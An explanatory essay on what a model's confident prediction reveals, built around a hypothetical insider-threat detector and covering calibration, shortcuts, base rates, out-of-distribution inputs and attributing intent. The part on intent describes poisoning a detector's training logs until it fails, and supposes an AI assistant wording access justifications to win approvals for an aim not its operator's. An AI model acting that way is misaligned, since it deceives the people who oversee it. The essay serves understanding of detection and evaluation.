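# What a Predictive Model's Confident Output Reveals: Signal, Data Artifact, Overfitting or Intent

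## What a confident prediction is and what could explain it

A predictive model is a computer program that takes a description of a case and returns a forecast about it, such as whether a scan contains a tumour, whether a borrower will default, or which word comes next in a sentence. Many models also assign a probability to their forecast, which is called the model's confidence. High confidence is sometimes strong evidence that the forecast is right, but it can also come from a quirk in how the data were collected, chance patterns in a small dataset, an input unlike anything in the training data, or someone deliberately shaping the input.

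Suppose a company trains a model on its staff access logs, which record who opened which file, when and from which machine. The model processes the past week's log for an employee named Keller and returns 0.97 for "preparing to steal data". This example is hypothetical, but *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Google has used since 2018 to find insider threats in its own logs.

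### From a log to a probability

The company starts with old records whose outcomes it knows. Its security staff label each employee-week as ordinary work, careless handling of files, or preparation for theft. The model is a formula with many adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a program runs an example through the formula, compares the output with the label, and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. It then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole dataset many times.

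*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal of training as the lowest average loss over the training examples. That average does not distinguish the features the company cares about from features that merely accompany the label. If an irrelevant feature tracks the label closely and is easier to learn, training will tend to favour it.

For each class the model computes a raw score, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With three classes and scores z₁, z₂ and z₃, the probability of class i is

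pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

Suppose Keller's week scores 6.0 for theft, 2.0 for ordinary work and 1.5 for carelessness. The exponentials of these scores are 403.4, 7.4 and 4.5, which add up to 415.3. Dividing each by the total gives 0.971, 0.018 and 0.011.

The three probabilities always sum to one, so the model has to divide all its probability among the available classes, even when none of them fits. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so scores of −6.0, −10.0 and −10.5 give the same 0.971. Keller's number therefore reflects theft's four-point lead over the next class and doesn't measure whether any class fit her week.

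Training also widens the gaps. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class, so raising that probability from 0.90 to 0.97 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.030. Training therefore keeps changing the parameters even after the model picks the right class for every training example. Calibration, which is whether 97 of 100 forecasts made at 0.97 come true, is a separate matter.

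A language model applies the same function to its whole vocabulary of tokens, the word fragments from which it builds text, to give each token a probability. A researcher can compute the model's confidence from these probabilities or prompt the model to write out a confidence figure, and the two results may differ.

### Testing the model

Before training, the company divides its labelled records into three parts. It uses the training data to set the model's parameters and the validation data to make other choices, such as the model's size or the score above which the model raises an alert. It holds back the test data until the end to estimate performance on records that influenced neither the parameters nor those choices. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, advise researchers to split off the test data early in collection and store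 them separately until the final evaluation.

Researchers often break this rule without noticing. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found what they call data snooping, at least in part, in 73% of them. The more common term is leakage, which means using information in training or evaluation that would not be available when a real prediction is made. For example, the company's logs might contain a field, "account suspended", that administrators fill in after an investigation. A model that relies on this field will do very well on old cases but be useless on Monday morning, when Keller's field is still blank. Dates cause a less obvious kind of leakage. If the company picks its training records at random from the whole year, the model will train on some records from December and then be tested on earlier ones from June.

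Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor measure for rare events. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used 381 ordinary logs and four threat logs, so a program that always answers "no threat" would be right 99% of the time. This is why two other measures are used, precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the model flags).

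The most widely used public data for this task, the CERT dataset from Carnegie Mellon University, supply an example. They simulate an organisation with 1,000 staff, and the release called r4.2 contains 70 malicious users, according to *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025). On that release, the detector in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reached a precision of 0.576 and a recall of 0.814. Those figures fit a detector that caught 57 of the 70 culprits and flagged 42 innocent users along with them. (The paper calls CERT a real enterprise dataset, which is a mistake.)

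A third measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Unlike precision, it does not depend on the base rate (how common the event is). *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) reports a model that recognised emotions in recorded speech with an AUC of 0.761 for "happy". The researchers then mixed coughs into only the happy recordings and retrained the model, and the AUC rose to 0.943. Judged by AUC alone, the second model would seem much better at recognising happiness.

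The researchers had provoked a shortcut, which is a model's reliance on a feature that predicts the label in its dataset but is not what the task is meant to measure. Arp and colleagues give an example closer to Keller's case. If most of the attacks in a dataset come from one region of the network, a model may learn to detect a range of addresses instead of attacks.

### Clever Hans

This problem is also named after a horse, Clever Hans. In Berlin in the early 1900s, the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited Hans, who tapped out answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. A commission that included a circus manager and the director of the zoo examined the pair in September 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled experiments with Hans.

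In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes showing the horse numbered cards. When the questioner knew the number on the card, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 trials. When nobody present knew it, he was right in 8% of 49 trials. In tests with large blinders, Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not.

Pfungst eventually spotted the cue. After posing a problem, a questioner bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. To check this, Pfungst made the movements on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20 without hesitation.

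If the questioner did not straighten up completely, Hans added a last tap with his other forefoot, which came down with more energy because of how he was standing. Pfungst wrote that to spectators this "simulated a high degree of mental certainty". The questioner's posture caused the emphasis, which could also accompany wrong answers.

Machine learning researchers now use the name too, most directly for an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs, a case that *Model Science* (2025) retells. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, treat "Clever Hans behaviour" and reliance on a shortcut as the same thing. Pfungst left a record of his trials, but *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) warns that the details of another often-told story, about a tank detector that had learned to recognise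 snow or trees, are shaky.

Pfungst's method also applies to predictive models. He changed one condition at a time and compared the results with what each theory of how Hans answered implied. Another thousand questions from people who knew the answers would have added to Hans's reputation without showing how he answered correctly, because each questioner would still have given him the cue.

### What could lie behind the 0.97

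The simplest possible explanation is that people who are about to steal data really do behave as Keller did last week. For example, *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020) lists a scripted attack from the CERT data in which a user who had never worked after hours or used removable drives starts to do both and uploads files to WikiLeaks. This doesn't prove that real thieves act this way, because the makers of the dataset decided what the thief would do. If the pattern does hold among real employees, the model should still work on next year's logs, in another office, and after a change of logging software.

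A data artifact is a pattern created by how people collected, labelled or processed the data. It holds in the dataset but not in the situation the prediction is about. For example, the company might switch on detailed logging only for staff already under suspicion. Known thieves would then have much longer logs than everyone else, and the model might learn to predict theft from log length. It would still pass its test, because the test records come from the same system and have the same quirk, but it would fail once the company logged everyone in equal detail.

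Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations that sampling creates from those that exist in the world, and illustrate the latter with water birds, which people do mostly photograph against water. In the company, most thieves may be people who are about to resign. A model that has only learned to spot resignations will keep much of its score on new data, but will wrongly flag honest leavers as thieves year after year. Whether this is a fault depends on the model's purpose. Arp and colleagues point out that a spurious correlation in one setting can be a valid signal in another, as signs of resignation would be in a model for planning recruitment.

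Models can also make predictions for the wrong reasons when their data are clean. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) examined models that look for unusual cases without labels, a common choice for access logs. It traced their wrong reasons more to the models' structure than to the data. That structure kept them from picking up the relevant features, however many examples they had.

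A model overfits when it learns patterns that occur by chance in the data used to train or select it and do not recur in new data from the same source. The company has few known thieves. If three of them happened to open the canteen menu just before they copied files, a flexible model can learn that pattern, and Keller may have matched it by opening the menu on Thursday. This is the easiest explanation to check, because performance should drop even on held-out records from the same logs. The check fails only if the developers have used those records to choose between versions of the model.

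An input may also be unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, meaning that it comes from a different source than the training data. Keller might work for a subsidiary that the company bought last month, where the backup software opens every file each night under the user's name. Softmax would still return three probabilities that sum to one. The model may remain excellent on the staff it was built for while giving strange scores to many of Keller's immediate colleagues. That would be a reason to distrust her 0.97, though it would not clear her. Kantchelian and colleagues regard insider threat detection as inherently an out-of-distribution problem, because they expect the next attack to differ from known ones in its actors, targets and methods.

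### Three senses of intent

The remaining explanation is intent, meaning that whoever produced the input had an aim that explains the pattern in it. In Keller's case, "intent" could refer to three different aims.

The most obvious explanation is that Keller plans to take the files. Access logs record actions, and a plan can at best be inferred from them. Facade ranks how unusual an access is, given the person's role, team and past contacts, and does not try to infer a plan. Its threat model covers both rogue employees and honest ones whom an outsider has tricked or whose passwords an outsider has stolen. The Facade paper also acknowledges that the system misses thefts of files that the thief uses in daily work. If Keller does have a plan, later data should show her pursuing it. For example, if the company blocks removable drives, she will look for another way to get the files out, which a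 quirk of the logging system would not cause her to do.

Someone may have planted the pattern by deliberately adding a regularity to the data to change what the model learns or outputs. A colleague with Keller's password could open files in her name to cast suspicion on her. A thief could open a confidential folder every day for months, until retraining makes the habit look normal. Steinmann and colleagues class such manipulation of training data as poisoning and note that intentional patterns can also be benign, such as watermarks that identify a model's owner.

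Kantchelian and colleagues tested poisoning on their own system by copying the events of a simulated attack into the training logs as normal activity. With up to four copies, analysts who audited one event in 100,000 would still have found part of the attack. At 256 copies or more, the system did worse than chance. If someone planted the pattern behind Keller's score, that pattern should be missing from any records the person could not reach.

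Intent can also mean an aim served by text that another AI system wrote. Suppose an AI assistant files Keller's access requests and adds a justification to each one. If it words the justifications to get the requests approved, the wording serves an aim that may be neither Keller's nor the company's. The pattern should then disappear when a person or a different system describes the same requests. AI authorship alone does not establish such an aim. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* used language models both to produce logs of insider threats and to detect the threats, and the logs were produced because researchers needed test material.

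Several of these explanations can be true at once. The detailed logging that lengthened Keller's records is an artifact, but somebody ordered it. If her manager did so because he suspected her, then the 0.97 reflects his suspicion, even though it looks like an independent finding to the company. He may have had good grounds, in which case the artifact and the theft are both real, or he may have wanted her gone. The company can't tell which by testing more records from the same logs. It would have to find out who asked for the logging, when, and why.

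Hans the horse got his correct answers from people who knew them, apart from a few that Pfungst attributed to chance. The commission was still right that nobody was cheating, because von Osten did not know he was moving his head.

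## Theory: what a confidence score measures

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, so one way to find out what Keller's 0.97 measures is to work out which probability minimizes that loss.

### Log loss and conditional probability

Suppose the training data contain many employee-weeks with exactly the same recorded features, and 70% of them carry the label "theft". The model has to return the same probability q for all of them, so its average log loss (the negative-logarithm loss that training usually minimises) on the group is

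L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7, where the average loss is 0.611. An answer of 0.97 would raise the average loss to 1.073, because the loss on the 30% of weeks without a theft is very large. An answer of 0.5 would give an average loss of 0.693. In general, if a fraction η of the matching cases carry the label, the average loss is lowest at q = η.

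Under a proper loss, the predictor with the lowest expected loss is the one that returns η, the conditional probability of the label given the input, for every input. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) starts from this standard result. If the company's model reached this ideal, 0.97 would mean that 97% of weeks with Keller's recorded features, drawn from the same source as the training data, carry the label "theft". The score would describe labels in that one source of data, but it would not explain why the features and the label go together.

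A real model comes close to the ideal only if it has enough training data, its formula is flexible enough, and the cases it is used on come from the same distribution as the training data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) notes that the guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data.

Even infinite data won't correct a model's confidence scores if its formula is too rigid to fit the true probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with a single feature, x, and two equally common classes. In class 0, x is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and in class 1 between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that range. Logistic regression, a simple and common model, can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps. The curve with the lowest log loss reaches roughly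 0.8 at x = 1, so cases just below x = 1 get a confidence of almost 0.8, although only half of them belong to class 1.

### Why confidence keeps growing

When data are scarce, a flexible model can often classify every training example correctly. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows how training proceeds after that point.

Suppose a two-class model computes a weighted sum of the features and predicts "theft" if the sum is positive. The margin m of a training case is the size of that sum, with a plus sign if the prediction is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. The model's confidence in the correct label is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the log loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). If the model gets every training case right, all the margins are positive, and doubling every weight doubles every margin. A margin of 2 gives a confidence of 0.881 and a loss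 of 0.127. Doubling it to 4 gives 0.982 and 0.018, and doubling it again to 8 gives 0.9997 and 0.0003.

Doubling the weights always lowers the loss, so no finite set of weights minimizes it. Doubling them doesn't change any prediction, because the boundary between the classes doesn't move. Soudry and colleagues proved that under gradient descent, the step-by-step training procedure, the weights grow slowly for as long as training continues, in proportion to ln t after t steps. The margin for the training cases nearest the boundary also grows like ln t, so the model's confidence on those cases approaches 1 with a shortfall of about 1/t.

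They also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After 50 passes over the training data, the network misclassified 12.4% of the validation images, with a validation loss of 0.52. After 4,000 passes it misclassified only 8.9%, but the loss had risen to 1.18. The network chose the right class more often but assigned worse probabilities, because it was extremely confident about many of the images it still got wrong. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports the same pattern in a 110-layer network, whose test error fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss on the test data got worse.

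The company has few known thieves and perhaps hundreds of recorded features, so some weighting will almost certainly separate its training records. Part of Keller's 0.97 may then reflect how long the training ran. If training had stopped when the weights behind her three scores were half their actual size, the scores would have been 3.0, 1.0 and 0.75, and softmax would have returned 0.81. With weights twice their actual size, it would have returned 0.9995. The classes rank in the same order in all three cases.

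This inflation is not inevitable. Błasiok and colleagues proved that a model is close to calibrated exactly when no smooth adjustment of its outputs would lower its expected loss by much. They suggest that deep networks often meet this condition because they are flexible enough to learn such an adjustment during training. But the condition concerns loss on new data. A model trained on a single pass through a vast dataset has nearly the same loss on new data as in training, whereas one trained on hundreds of passes through a small dataset may not.

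### Calibration and its limits

Calibration can be checked without looking inside the model. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, a share p of the predictions made with confidence p are correct. Since few predictions have exactly the same confidence, researchers sort them into bins and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

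ECE = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose the company checks 1,000 predictions on held-out records and gets these results:

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0050 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0050 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.0105 |
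| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.0180 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 450 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.0405 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.079. Overall, the model is right 77.0% of the time with an average confidence of 83.9%, a difference of 0.069. The ECE is larger because the model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident elsewhere, and taking absolute values stops these errors from cancelling across bins. Errors in opposite directions within a single bin still cancel.

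ECE also depends on sample size. If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions at 0.9, it may easily get eight or ten of them right, and either result raises the measured ECE purely by chance. Minderer and colleagues warn that ECE estimates can be strongly biased and that many variants are in use, so values from different papers are hard to compare.

A low ECE doesn't mean a model is useful. If one employee-week in 1,000 ends in theft, a model that returns 0.001 for everybody is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish Keller from anyone else.

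A perfectly calibrated score can rest entirely on an artifact. Consider again the company that switches on detailed logging only for staff already under suspicion. Suppose that 97% of the weeks with very long logs are thefts, and that the model returns 0.97 whenever the log is long, ignoring everything else. On held-out records from the same system, 97% of those predictions come true, so the gap in that bin is zero. Training has also worked as it should, since 0.97 is the conditional probability of the label given a long log. If the company then starts logging all 10,000 employees in detail, the model returns 0.97 for every one of them. If ten are thieves, only one in a thousand of those predictions is correct.

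Calibration compares only scores and outcomes, so it can't reveal this problem. Good calibration on fresh held-out records is evidence against overfitting. But a real sign of theft, a logging artifact and a pattern that a colleague planted throughout the records would all recur in the held-out records, so the check does little to distinguish them.

### Correcting for the base rate

Thefts are rare, so developers often train a model on data with a much higher proportion of thefts than occurs in use. For simplicity, we can merge ordinary work and carelessness into one class, "no theft", and assume that exactly half of the company's training records were thefts. A confidence of 0.97 then corresponds to odds of 0.97/0.03, or about 32 to 1.

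The odds before looking at the log were 1 to 1 in the training data, so the log itself supplied the whole factor of 32. This factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed data are under one hypothesis than under another. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If one employee-week in 1,000 really ends in theft, the starting odds are 1 to 999:

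odds of theft = 32.3 × (1/999) = 0.0324

probability of theft = 0.0324 / 1.0324 ≈ 3.1%

Counting cases gives the same answer. Imagine 100,000 employee-weeks, of which 100 are thefts. If 9.7% of the thefts and 0.3% of the other weeks produce a log like Keller's, the company will see about 10 such logs from thieves and 300 from everyone else. Theft is about 31 times more probable given the log than without it, but Keller is still very probably innocent. The true probability that she stole would reach 97% only if the likelihood ratio were about 32,300, for which a model trained on balanced classes would output a confidence of 0.99997.

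For two classes, the general rule is to multiply the model's odds by the event's odds in use and divide by its odds in the training data. The rule needs no retraining, but it depends on two assumptions. The score must be calibrated on the balanced data, and theft weeks and other weeks must each look the same in use as they did in training, with only their proportions changed. An artifact violates the second assumption. Once the company logs everyone in detail, a long log is equally common among thieves and honest staff, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and Keller's probability of theft falls back to 0.1%. The 3.1% is therefore valid only if the pattern behind her score is real.

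### Inputs far from the training data

Neither calibration nor the base-rate correction covers an input unlike anything in the training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, for a large family of neural networks, confidence rises as inputs move far from the training data in almost every direction.

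A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant, and applies a function to the result. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For any input, each unit is either on (its output is positive) or off (its output is zero). As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network only adds and multiplies by constants, so its scores are linear in the input: fₖ(x) = vₖ·x + aₖ for each class k.

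The network thus divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region its scores follow one linear formula. The proof then multiplies an input x by a growing factor α and follows the class scores:

1. As α grows, the point αx moves outwards along a straight line. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it, so the path can't leave a region and come back later. Since there are finitely many regions, the path eventually enters one and stays there for good.
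2. In that last region the score of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ. Unless two classes tie for the largest value of vₖ·x, one class has the largest, and its lead over each of the others grows in proportion to α.
3. Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores. With every gap growing without limit, the confidence in the leading class approaches 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have the same vₖ within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider almost certain for a normally trained network. Ties can then occur only in a negligible set of directions, which is why the result holds for "almost every" direction.

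Suppose the leading class in a two-class problem is ahead by 0.5α − 1. Its confidence is 0.73 at α = 4, 0.98 at α = 10, and 0.9999 at α = 20. The theorem doesn't determine which class leads, so the model could confidently label a log far outside the company's experience as either "ordinary work" or "theft".

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel brightness is limited to between 0 and 1, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. They therefore also tested networks on images of random noise, looking for the smallest α at which a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then forced the scaled images back into the permitted brightness range. Confidence still exceeded 95% on 98.7% of these images for the digit network and on 99.9% for the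 CIFAR-10 network.

Confidence was lower on unscaled noise but still substantial. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.95 confidence on its own test images, 0.83 on noise, and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes. The digit network averaged only 0.46 on noise. High confidence on strange inputs is therefore common in practice but varies widely between networks.

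Access logs fall between images and the unbounded inputs of the theorem. The number of files that one user name can open in a week has no natural limit, and the backup software in Keller's subsidiary might multiply it by a thousand. If the company's model is a ReLU network that receives raw counts, this is close to the case the theorem covers. Developers can weaken the effect by capping the counts or using their logarithms.

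High confidence far from the training data depends on the network's scores as well as on softmax. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump shrinks towards zero, so the scores become equal and softmax gives each class the same probability. In a ReLU network, dividing all the scores by a constant only raises the α at which confidence gets close to 1. Training on noise images with a low target confidence helped more but didn't remove the problem. It raised the median α for CIFAR-10 from 8.1 to 45.3, and left it at 9.9 for a similar dataset with 100 classes. The other possible remedy is a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

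The theorem doesn't extend to every modern architecture. Some networks rescale their internal values at each layer, which can cancel the effect of α. Language models take tokens from a fixed vocabulary as input, and tokens can't be multiplied by α.

### How well calibrated image models are

Calibration has changed between generations of models. Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that the average confidence of a small network from the 1990s closely matched its accuracy, while that of a modern 110-layer network was well above its accuracy. In their experiments, calibration got worse with greater depth, greater width and less weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The researchers did not claim to have shown causes, but these trends fit the mathematics of separable data.

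"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" also popularised a simple fix, temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one constant chosen on held-out data. With a temperature of 2, Keller's 0.97 would become 0.81. The ranking of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

Four years later Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models from 16 families and found that the newest were among the best calibrated. Their calibration also deteriorated more slowly when images were blurred or otherwise corrupted. The number of training images did not explain the improvement. Within one family, raising it from 1.3 million to 300 million left the ECE after temperature scaling essentially unchanged. Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture mattered more.

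Some newer models err in the opposite direction. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three recent image models that had been through extensive pretraining (training on large general datasets before the task itself) and found all three underconfident on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while an older model, the Vision Transformer, was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively.

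The recent models made more mistakes on corrupted images, yet their ECE fell. Corruption tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offsets the error in a model that starts out underconfident. The lower ECE would be a poor reason to trust such a model on unfamiliar inputs. Recalibrating EVA, one of the three models, with temperature scaling removed its initial underconfidence and raised its ECE on the most heavily corrupted images by 0.034.

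Results from web photographs also failed to carry over to medicine. On four sets of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks, an older type of architecture, were consistently better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation. The common claim that neural networks are overconfident is therefore too general to settle whether Keller's 0.97 is too high. To find out, the company would have to measure its model's calibration on its own recent records.

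An ECE of zero can hide errors that cancel out across groups. Suppose a model returns 0.80 for each of 100 engineers and 100 sales staff, and is right about 95 of the engineers and 65 of the sales staff. It is right 80% of the time overall, so the ECE is zero, but the score is too low for the engineers and too high for the sales staff. The company could discover this only if it thought to check each department separately.

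*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a way to look for such groups without naming them in advance. The method subtracts the model's probability from the outcome, 1 or 0, for each prediction. It then trains a second model to place cases with similar errors close together, and averages the errors among neighbours. The paper tests 12 language models on four benchmarks. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall figure, and that region contained 41% of the test cases on average. The method finds where the probabilities are wrong and in which direction, but it doesn't explain why.

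### Token-based and stated confidence in language models

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a language model's token-based and stated confidence are not interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on the other.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared the two on identical answers. They asked five open models questions from four datasets and had each model write its best guess along with the probability that the guess was correct. They then computed a token-based score for the same guess, the geometric mean of its token probabilities, in different contexts. In one context the guess followed the bare question, and in another it followed the full prompt that had originally produced it. These are the averages over the 20 combinations of model and dataset:

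| Confidence | ECE | AUC (right answers against wrong ones) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in words | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token-based, after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token-based, after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The two token-based rows have almost the same ECE, but their errors are in opposite directions. After the bare question, the average token-based confidence was 0.149, too low in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the original prompt, it was 0.732, too high in all 20. The answers were identical, and only the text before them changed. In 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the context also changed which kind of confidence was better calibrated.

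A token probability measures how likely a piece of text is to come next. That likelihood depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on whether the answer is true. If the company used a language model to classify Keller's week, a token-based score of 0.97 would mean little without the exact prompt.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. A statement that is about equally common with right and wrong answers has a likelihood ratio near 1, so it should barely change a reader's estimate of whether the answer is right. When Kim and Kang inserted ready-made answers and let the models write only the probability, the probabilities hardly separated correct answers from plausible wrong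 ones.

The models may have the relevant information despite the poor figures. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in the models' internal numbers, but it was almost unrelated to the signal behind the stated confidence.

Further training can make stated confidence better calibrated. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) took the most common of several sampled answers and averaged the confidence stated with it. Training for calibration reduced the ECE of this average from 0.176 to 0.097 on in-distribution questions, and from 0.305 to 0.182 on out-of-distribution ones. The out-of-distribution error was already larger before this training, so unfamiliarity with the questions may not fully explain the remaining difference.

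Most of these measurements come from open models of moderate size, and the largest one Kim and Kang tested had 72 billion parameters. The results may not hold for the most capable commercial systems.

High confidence is also weak evidence that a problem is easy. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured the difficulty of competition mathematics problems by the share of other models that got them wrong. The average uncertainty in a model's token probabilities had a rank correlation with difficulty of only about 0.25 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). Rewording each problem in seven ways and counting how often the answers disagreed gave a correlation of about 0.54. One model solved a problem that three quarters of the other models had failed, but on the seven rewordings it gave the correct answer twice, a wrong one three times, and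 no usable answer twice.

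## Theory: when a pattern can be attributed to intent

The company can check whether files left the building, but it can't look up what Keller was aiming to do the week before. In an influential account, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may still ascribe aims to a thing when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He described several strategies for making such predictions, which he called stances. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever serves its desires, given its beliefs.

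*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. Someone could claim that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but would then have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it heats when the room is too cold" and "it tries to keep the room at the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, such as the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

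The case for an aim therefore depends on likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the pattern is given the aim with how probable it is under each of the other descriptions.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compute the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. They describe a device by its reactions, meaning what it does in response to each input. They describe an agent by its goal, plus the rule that it takes the best available move towards that goal except for an occasional error. Many devices and many goals could produce the same path, so they average the probability of the path over all the candidates on each side, weighting each by its prior probability. If the odds start out even, Bayes' rule gives

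P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

They tried this on a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the only possible goals. A device could react only to its own last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, which still allows about 280 trillion different sets of reactions. The published likelihoods imply these odds:

| Path | Odds |
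|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | More than 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Going straight to a balloon | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| 100 random moves | About 12 to 1 for a device |

An agent can be recognisable even when it is inefficient. The 66-step path wasted many moves, but the balloon was hard to reach, and no simple set of reactions explained the path well.

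The result for the random path is less reassuring. The calculation gave a 92% probability of a device because the only options were "agent" and "device". The path would have been about 20 times more probable under a third hypothesis, that each move had a probability of one in four regardless of the surroundings, than under the device hypothesis.

The result also depends on which agents the calculation includes. One path headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When Orseau and colleagues allowed only agents with a single fixed goal, the odds were about a trillion to one in favour of a device. When they allowed agents to change goals, the odds for the same path became about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent.

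### Ten moves towards a door

A smaller example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. A walker in a wide corridor can step in any of four directions, and makes ten moves, all towards a door. Consider three explanations:

- The walker moves at random, choosing each direction with probability 1/4.
- The walker is an agent with one of 100 equally likely goals and takes the best move 90% of the time. The door is the only goal for which all ten moves are best.
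- The walker is a mechanism that drifts in one of four equally likely directions and moves in that direction 90% of the time.

| Explanation | Calculation | Probability of the ten moves |
|---|---|---|
| Random walking | 0.25¹⁰ | 0.00000095 |
| Agent | 0.01 × 0.9¹⁰ | 0.0035 |
| Drift | 0.25 × 0.9¹⁰ | 0.087 |

(The other 99 goals and the other three directions add so little that the table leaves them out.)

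The observations are about 3,700 times as likely under the agent hypothesis as under random walking. If these were the only two explanations and started out equally likely, the probability of an agent would be 99.97%. But the observations are 25 times as likely under drift as under the agent hypothesis. If all three explanations started out equally likely, the probability of an agent would be less than 4%.

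The factor 0.9¹⁰ is the same for the agent and the drift, so the ten moves don't favor either explanation. The 25-to-1 advantage for drift comes entirely from the starting assumptions, which give the door a probability of 1/100 and the drift direction a probability of 1/4. If 25 of the goals lay in the same direction as the door, the two explanations would be equally probable. If we knew beforehand that any agent in this corridor must be heading for one of two doors, the agent would be favored by 2 to 1.

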